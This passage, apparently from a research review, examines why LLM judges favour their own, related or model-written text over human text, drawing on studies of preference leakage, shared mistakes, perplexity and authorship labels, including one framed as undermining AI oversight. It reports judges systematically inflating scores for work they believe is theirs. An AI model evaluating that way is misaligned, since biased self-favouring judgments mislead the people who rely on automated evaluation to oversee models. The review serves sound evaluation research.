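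The drop also fits the mixed case, in which a judge concludes that it wrote a text because the text is predictable. Awuni and colleagues did not ask the judges to identify their own answers.

The remaining 0.116 does not measure recognition either. The log-probabilities cover only the opening of each answer, so some of the remainder may come from familiar text further on. An average per token can also miss a familiar structure, such as the order of arguments. The siblings may share opinions that raise the score without making the wording much more predictable. Awuni and colleagues propose a better test, which varies how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

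### Models trained on the judge's text

A developer can make an unrelated model resemble the judge by training it on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had no chat training, to avoid any style the models might already have picked up from other chatbots. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each small model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students.

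The study's measure of bias compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the rival's teacher. For one student, it simplifies to

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{rival}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{rival}}}$$

A student scores 20% if it wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher. The score for a pair of teachers is the average of their two students' scores. It was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini judged their Mistral students.

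Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Bias toward the related student |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but another series | 2.8% |

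The bias weakens as the judge and the writer become less closely related, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But judges don't always favor related models. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias when each compared its own students, the models trained on its answers, with the other's (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students). The two sets of training answers may have been too similar in style for the students to differ much.

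The researchers also tested whether the judges could identify text by their students, but the judges mostly did no better than chance. Shown one text at a time, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8%. With pairs of texts, they were right 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8% of the time, so Llama tended to pick the wrong text. BERT, a small language model trained to sort the answers by student, was right 82.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. The students had clearly inherited traits from their teachers, but the teachers could not use these to identify their students' text.

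This counts against the idea that judges favor their students because they knowingly recognize the text, but the judges could still recognize it without being able to report it.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their distinctive style. The bias fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini students and from 18.8% to 14.6% for the Llama and Gemini students. Removing formatting had a similar effect, while changing only the wording had a smaller one. Both explanations allow style to matter, so the recognition test is more useful than the rewriting for deciding between them.

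The bias also depended on how the student learned from its teacher. It was 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's text, but 5.2% for students that learned only from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, not from answers the teacher wrote. Resembling the judge's writing therefore helped a student more than being trained on the judge's preferences. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training may have changed the students by different amounts.

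### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge may also favor a related model because they are wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. If c is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, similarity is

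$$\kappa_p = \frac{c - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would both be right on 36% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 5%, so they would agree on 41% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, they exceed chance by 29 percentage points out of a possible 59, which gives a similarity of about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so two models that disagree narrowly count as more similar than two that disagree confidently.

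Nine judges, without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its sibling Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). A model's similarity to the judge correlated with the score the judge gave it, at 0.84 on average. After controlling for the model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine.

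The shared belief explanation from the reading test also applies to other models' text, and it can explain this without familiar wording or recognition. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 100 questions, but one gives the judge's own wrong answer on 50 of them and the other on 20. A judge that grades by its own answers will mark 50 of the first model's answers as correct and 20 of the second's.

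Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation. Models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and the study did not measure style or perplexity. The result still matters for the four-family panel, because models in a family that share training data probably share mistakes. The panel's lift could therefore come partly from judges agreeing with an answer's content, even though its open-ended prompts seldom have a single right answer.

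### Model-written text against human text

The largest preferences appear when one of the two texts is by a person. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote their own versions. The same models then read a human-written and a model-written version, in both orders and with no author named, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written version.

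| Item | Written by | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, who could also say they had no preference. A gap of 53 points is hard to explain by the choice of assistants, but one of 11 or 12 points could be much smaller with a larger group.

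Two other experiments found the same tendency. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small judges compare human and model summaries of about 100 words each. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even when the other came from a model with only one billion parameters. Most of the judges favored the model's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. They may be rewarding whatever makes the text unlike human writing, or they may just have little reason to choose either summary when the two are nearly identical.

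*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories with 100 by five models. On a five-point scale for novelty, people gave the human stories 3.03 and the models' stories 3.18, a difference that was not significant. An LLM judge gave the human stories 4.20 and the models' stories 4.90. It also gave every model-written story the maximum score for creativity and five other qualities, so those scores did not distinguish between the five models.

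The same judge gave lower scores to stories it found less predictable, on all 11 qualities it rated. This appears to support the familiarity explanation. But the model-written stories all scored 5 for creativity, so the correlation for that quality must come from differences among the human stories or from the gap between the two groups. If it comes from the gap, predictability may only indicate which stories a model wrote. The judge also rewarded five models equally, so it wasn't favoring itself, although Tutone and colleagues call its preference for model-written stories self-preference.

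*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers prefer papers written by LLMs. Those papers were shorter than the human ones and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Judges may be rewarding these traits as well as predictability, since long words and varied vocabulary are not obvious signs of predictable text.

### Is there an extra preference for the judge's own model?

The same five models wrote the descriptions in *AI–AI bias* and chose between them, so the data can also show whether each model has an additional preference for its own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Dmitrij Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and arranged them in a grid of writers and choosers for each kind of item. Żatuchin removed the effects of each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general liking for model-written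 text, then measured how much preference remained when a model judged its own descriptions.

The remaining premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test whether the combined premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the result isn't statistically significant.

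The null result makes a large premium unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. Simulations suggest that the combined test would detect a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time. A test on films alone would detect a 5-point premium only 42% of the time. The simulations also give every model the same premium. If some models favor their own text and others are harsher on theirs, as Popov found with newer models, the average could be close to zero even if individual models had substantial biases.

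The film result deserves attention even though it is not statistically significant. The models wrote product descriptions from a list of features and abstracts from the full paper, but they wrote film summaries from only a title and a year. A film summary therefore reflects what the model remembers, and the same model might later judge that summary more accurate because it shares the same beliefs about the film. This would produce a premium, and the estimate is highest for films.

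The reanalysis conflicts less than it seems to with the 6.7-point lift in the four-family panel, because the two measures differ. In the panel, the judges used for comparison also favored their own families, sometimes against the family in question. If each judge adds 5 points to its own family's answers, a family gains 5 points from its own judge and loses an average of 1.7 from the others, which makes a lift of 6.7. The comparable figure is thus about 5 points, barely above the reanalysis's upper limit of 4.6.

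A preference for the judge's own text does appear in other settings. According to the University of Maryland (2026), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applications may systematically prefer résumés they wrote themselves. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also reanalyzed Tan and colleagues' experiment with retrieved and generated passages. The reading models' bias toward the generated passage averaged 0.595 when they had written it, 0.555 when a sibling had, and 0.393 when a model from another family had. Familiarity predicts a similar gradient, but the passages also expressed their writers' beliefs, which siblings may share.

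### Mistaken recognition or a shared taste?

The preference for GPT-4's product descriptions in *AI–AI bias* was high for every judge, from 77% to 95%, with little or no extra preference for the judge's own model. Familiarity alone doesn't predict this pattern very well. If an unrelated model's text has twice the perplexity of a related model's, as in the four-family panel, a judge should also find its own descriptions noticeably more predictable than another model's, and favor them. A preference for model prose that all the judges share explains the results more simply. Developers train chat models toward similar ideas of a good answer, and judges may reward the result for its clarity, tone or completeness.

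Mistaken recognition could produce the same pattern. A judge that can distinguish model-written text from human text, but not its own text from another model's, might mistake any other model's text for its own. Ackerman and Panickssery found roughly this ability in Llama 3 8B once all the texts were the same length. In the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, human summaries were also the easiest for all three judges to distinguish from their own.

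A judge that mistakes other models' text for its own should say it wrote that text, but many judges rarely do. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it almost never claimed to have written it, even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim summaries no matter who wrote them. Despite this difference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred model-written product descriptions to human-written ones. Most of the newer models that Bai and colleagues tested also rarely claimed any text. If mistaken recognition explains the preference for model-written text, it must happen without the judge reporting it, or only when the judge compares two texts.

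Self-recognition is also a poor fit for the four-family panel, where models wrote both answers. A judge would have to mistake a related model's text for its own more often than an unrelated model's, but the teacher models in *Preference Leakage* could not recognize text from students trained on their answers. Familiarity and shared opinions explain the preference for related models with fewer assumptions.

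Measuring each judge's perplexity on the descriptions in *AI–AI bias* would help separate familiarity from a shared taste. If familiarity matters, a judge should favor descriptions that have lower perplexity for it than for the other judges. If the judges share a taste that has little to do with perplexity, these differences in perplexity should not affect their choices.

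## What authorship labels do when the text stays the same

Authorship labels can change whether a judge identifies a text as its own while the words stay the same. This makes them a more direct test of whether self-recognition causes a judge to favor a text, which comparing judges can't show. If only familiarity mattered, the labels would have no effect.

### Swapped labels in the 2024 experiment

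Panickssery and colleagues tested the effect of labels by changing only the prompt. They again asked each judge which of two summaries it preferred, but followed each summary with a note naming its source. The names were correct in one condition and swapped in the other. The table shows each judge's preference for the summary it actually wrote, and the last column averages the two labeled conditions. Each summary carries each name once in that average, so the effects of the names should roughly cancel, leaving the preference for the text itself.

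| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Average with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.525 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.535 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.915 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.430 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.970 |

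On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred whichever summary carried their own name. GPT-4's preference for its own text nearly disappeared once the labels canceled out, falling from 0.705 to 0.525. We would expect this if GPT-4 had favored its unlabeled summaries because it judged them to be its own, and the labels then replaced that judgment. But GPT-4 may also have relied less on the summaries because the labels were an easy cue, whatever its original reason for favoring them.

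On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels changed GPT-4's score by only 0.05, and its strong preference for its own text remained. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries better on this dataset than on XSUM, so that recognition may have outweighed the false labels. Alternatively, its preference may have come from features of the text unrelated to authorship.

Llama 2's preference for its own summaries rose sharply whether the labels were correct or swapped, which fits neither explanation. If it had followed the labels, its score would have been much lower when they were swapped, and if it had ignored them, its score would have stayed near 0.51. This is another reason to doubt the paper's Llama 2 figures.

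Even the XSUM result may reflect reputation, since GPT-4 might prefer any summary with the name of a well-regarded model on it.

### Choosing story ingredients instead of writing

Chae and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fixed pool of 200 story constraints. Each constraint is a pre-written sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. They asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 most useful constraints for a single story, which produced 300 selections in total. The study avoided model names, and it avoided model-written prose because no model wrote a story.

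The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, three times each. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on each other) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The largest difference was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The smaller of the two Qwen models underrated its own selections the most relative to the others, scoring them 0.90 points lower.

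To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a model of the form

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection}$$

"Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for how generously the judge scores, how good the selecting model's choices usually are, and how good this particular selection is. The estimate of self-preference (β_S) was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two judges gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

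Two judges with almost no preference of their own can still raise the estimate this much. Suppose a judge gives everything 5.5, and the other judges rate its selections one point below average. The model then predicts that the judge will give its own selections 4.5. Because it actually gives them 5.5, it appears to favor itself by one point.

The researchers also kept all ten judges and let the strength of self-preference differ between them. The average was again 0.18 points but no longer significant, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, so some judges may well favor their own selections while others are harsher on theirs. The experiment found no common self-preference clearly above zero among these judges, but it did not rule out self-preference in individual judges.

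### "Your own selection"

For the labeled experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had given nearly equal scores when it saw no labels. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other came from another model. The judge then scored each selection on its own, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label crediting "another language model". With 40 pairs per judge and three repetitions, this made 4,800 judgments. The average scores were:

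| Who really made the selection | Labeled "your own selection" | Labeled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores when the text was labeled as their own. The effect was larger for originality and dimensionality (0.53 and 0.57 points) than for coherence and tellability (0.29 and 0.32).

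This is strong evidence that a judge's score can depend on who it thinks made something. The gain was the same whether the judge or another model had actually made the selection. Because the label came before the selection, it could have raised scores by making the text that followed more predictable, but then the gain should have been larger for the judge's own selections, since those are the constraints it tends to choose.

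Much of the effect is a penalty for text labeled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, scores were about 0.15 points higher with the "own" label than with no label, and about 0.28 points lower with the "another language model" label. Six judges showed both changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the increase but no significant change under the "another language model" label, while GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

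The wording of the labels could explain some of this penalty. Only one of the two phrases mentions a language model, and judges may score work lower when it is attributed to one. Adding a label such as "a human editor" would show whether judges mark down all work attributed to others or only work attributed to AI.

In a further test, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, a much smaller effect relative to the length of the scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility by 0.12 points. Simple favoritism would not lower any score, so the label may have led judges to see a proposal as bolder and therefore harder to carry out.

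### Does the unlabeled result count against familiarity?

Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against the familiarity explanation. They reason that each model has its own pattern of choices, so a judge should find its own selections the most familiar and favor them. On average, the judges did not. As evidence of these patterns, a simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

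The models differed widely around that average. The classifier identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only 4 of Grok 4.3's and 3 of Mistral Large 3's. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints. Two by Mistral shared fewer than 3, compared with 2 expected from random choice, so Mistral's selections had hardly any pattern that could be familiar to it.

A recognizable pattern of choices is also different from predictable text. The researchers did not measure or vary perplexity. A judge will find a pre-written sentence about equally predictable whoever picked it, and the models picked sentences for their usefulness, which could favor surprising ones, so their own selections may have had no lower perplexity than anyone else's. If so, the familiarity explanation correctly predicts that the shared self-preference would disappear when the experiment removed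 each judge's own wording.

The result may be better evidence about shared belief than about familiarity. Each model selected the constraints it considered most useful, yet the judges did not consistently rate their own selections higher. But they were not rating usefulness, so they could have still considered their selections useful and found them unoriginal.

The label effect is separate from familiarity, as the researchers point out, but it doesn't explain self-preference without labels. Five of the ten models have open weights, so researchers could measure their perplexity on every selection and check whether more predictable selections get higher scores.

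### Medical answers with the names revealed

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found nearly the opposite pattern. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question. The judges saw no author names and were instructed not to try to work out who wrote the answers.

The study measures self-preference by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. If a judge ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is two positions. The bias averaged 1.22 positions and ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

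Some of the measured bias comes from the other judges, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If every judge moved its own answer up by the same amount, a measured bias of 1.22 would correspond to a move of about 1.07 positions. Differences in answer quality can't explain the rest, since all the judges ranked the same answers. But physicians haven't yet checked the rankings, so it is unclear which judges are closer to the truth.

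The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions, this time labeling every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The change was statistically significant overall, but Claude Opus 5 was the only individual judge with a significant change. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias barely changed, from 2.98 to 2.90.

The researchers conclude that judges respond more to style, formatting or ways of reasoning than to explicit knowledge of who wrote an answer. This fits both the familiarity explanation and shared beliefs about what a good medical answer contains. If uncertainty about authorship had been reducing self-preference, revealing the names should have increased it.

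The names might have added nothing because the judges had already recognized their own answers. This is unlikely to be true of all eight, since most models recognize their own text poorly without training, although seeing several answers together makes recognition easier. The names could also have had effects that canceled out. A judge might have rated its own answer higher when it was labeled, but also rated another answer higher because it carried a respected rival's name. A judge could also have tried to correct for its bias. The study used only correct names, so it can't separate these possibilities. Swapping the names, as in the 2024 experiment, would help.

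The two 2026 experiments got opposite results, but they differ in too many ways to identify one cause. The medical judges compared eight full answers, while the judges of story constraints gave a subjective score to a list of sentences. A label may matter more when the judge has less other evidence. The phrase "your own selection" also directly identifies the work as the judge's, while a name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own.

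### Real names and reputations

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) shows the effects of reputation most clearly. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. They then voted for the best post for each title with no author labels, with correct labels and with two sets of false labels. The table shows how often two of the judges chose their own posts.

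| Label on the judge's own posts | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Correct | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| A rival's name | 51.4% (as Claude) | 54.2% (as ChatGPT), 18.5% (as Gemini) |

When choosing among three unlabeled posts, both judges favored their own. Correct labels made Claude look more biased toward itself and Gemini look harshly self-critical. But Gemini chose its own posts more than half the time when they were labeled as Claude's, and Claude mostly stopped choosing its own when they were labeled as Gemini's. The simplest explanation is that both judges associate Claude's name with high quality and Gemini's with low quality.

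Saraf and colleagues write that under the first set of false labels, judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own. Their two examples don't support this, since Gemini favored posts labeled as Claude's and Claude favored posts labeled as ChatGPT's. Each vote also depends on the names attached to the other two posts, so a post can gain votes only because a rival now has an unpopular name. Votes changed by up to 50 percentage points, while scores for separate qualities such as coherence changed by at most 12. With only ten titles, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

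Newer models don't consistently favor text labeled with their own family's name. Popov asked the three judges from the study of model-written texts to score four human-written documents, changing only a filename such as "Document_from_Claude". Compared with rival names, the judge's own family's name raised the average score by 0.05 points out of 10 for Gemini 4 Argon and lowered it by 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's average combines large effects in opposite directions, including an increase of 0.75 points for an exam answer and a decrease of 0.56 for a book extract. Each combination of document and filename had 152 scores, so these differences are not random noise, but four documents are too few to show what determines their direction.

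Telling a judge that it is a different model can separate the effect of a model's reputation from the effect of the judge's view of itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) does this with a word-association task, in which a model matches names such as GPT and Claude with pleasant and unpleasant words. With no information about its identity, GPT-4o favored GPT over Claude in 51% of its answers, about chance level. This rose to 91% when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.4% when it was told it was Claude. Models also favored "Kingo", an invented model with no reputation, when they were given that name.

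The effect also appeared in ratings, but it was much smaller. GPT-4o used a seven-point scale to rate a proposal for security software that named either GPT or Claude as its underlying model. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the GPT version 5.71 and the Claude version 5.55. When told it was Claude, it gave them 5.47 and 5.62. None of these tasks involved judging the model's own writing, but they suggest that a name can influence a judge through the judge's supposed identity as well as the name's reputation. They also suggest that GPT-4o may not know which name is its own unless the prompt supplies it.

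### From a stated author to an inferred one

The label experiments show that a judge can score a text higher because it attributes the text to itself. They don't show that a judge does this without a label, and a request to grade an answer doesn't include an instruction to identify the author.

Even a judge that did form a belief about whether it wrote a text would usually be unsure. Suppose the full label effect is 0.43 points and grows in proportion to the judge's confidence. If the judge puts the chance that it wrote a text at 55% for its own texts and 45% for other models' texts, recognition would add only 0.04 points to the scores of its own texts. That effect falls within the interval around zero in the unlabeled experiment with story constraints, which therefore can't rule out recognition either. Recognition would produce a large bias only if the judge were much more confident that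 it wrote its own texts than that it wrote the others.

How the judge learns about authorship also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating authorship outright barely changed models' ratings of identical content, while placing the content in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation changed them more. A judge's own inference that it wrote a text could likewise have a stronger or weaker effect than a label. Measuring that effect would require recording the probability the judge assigns to having written each unlabeled text, then changing that probability without adding a label or altering the words.
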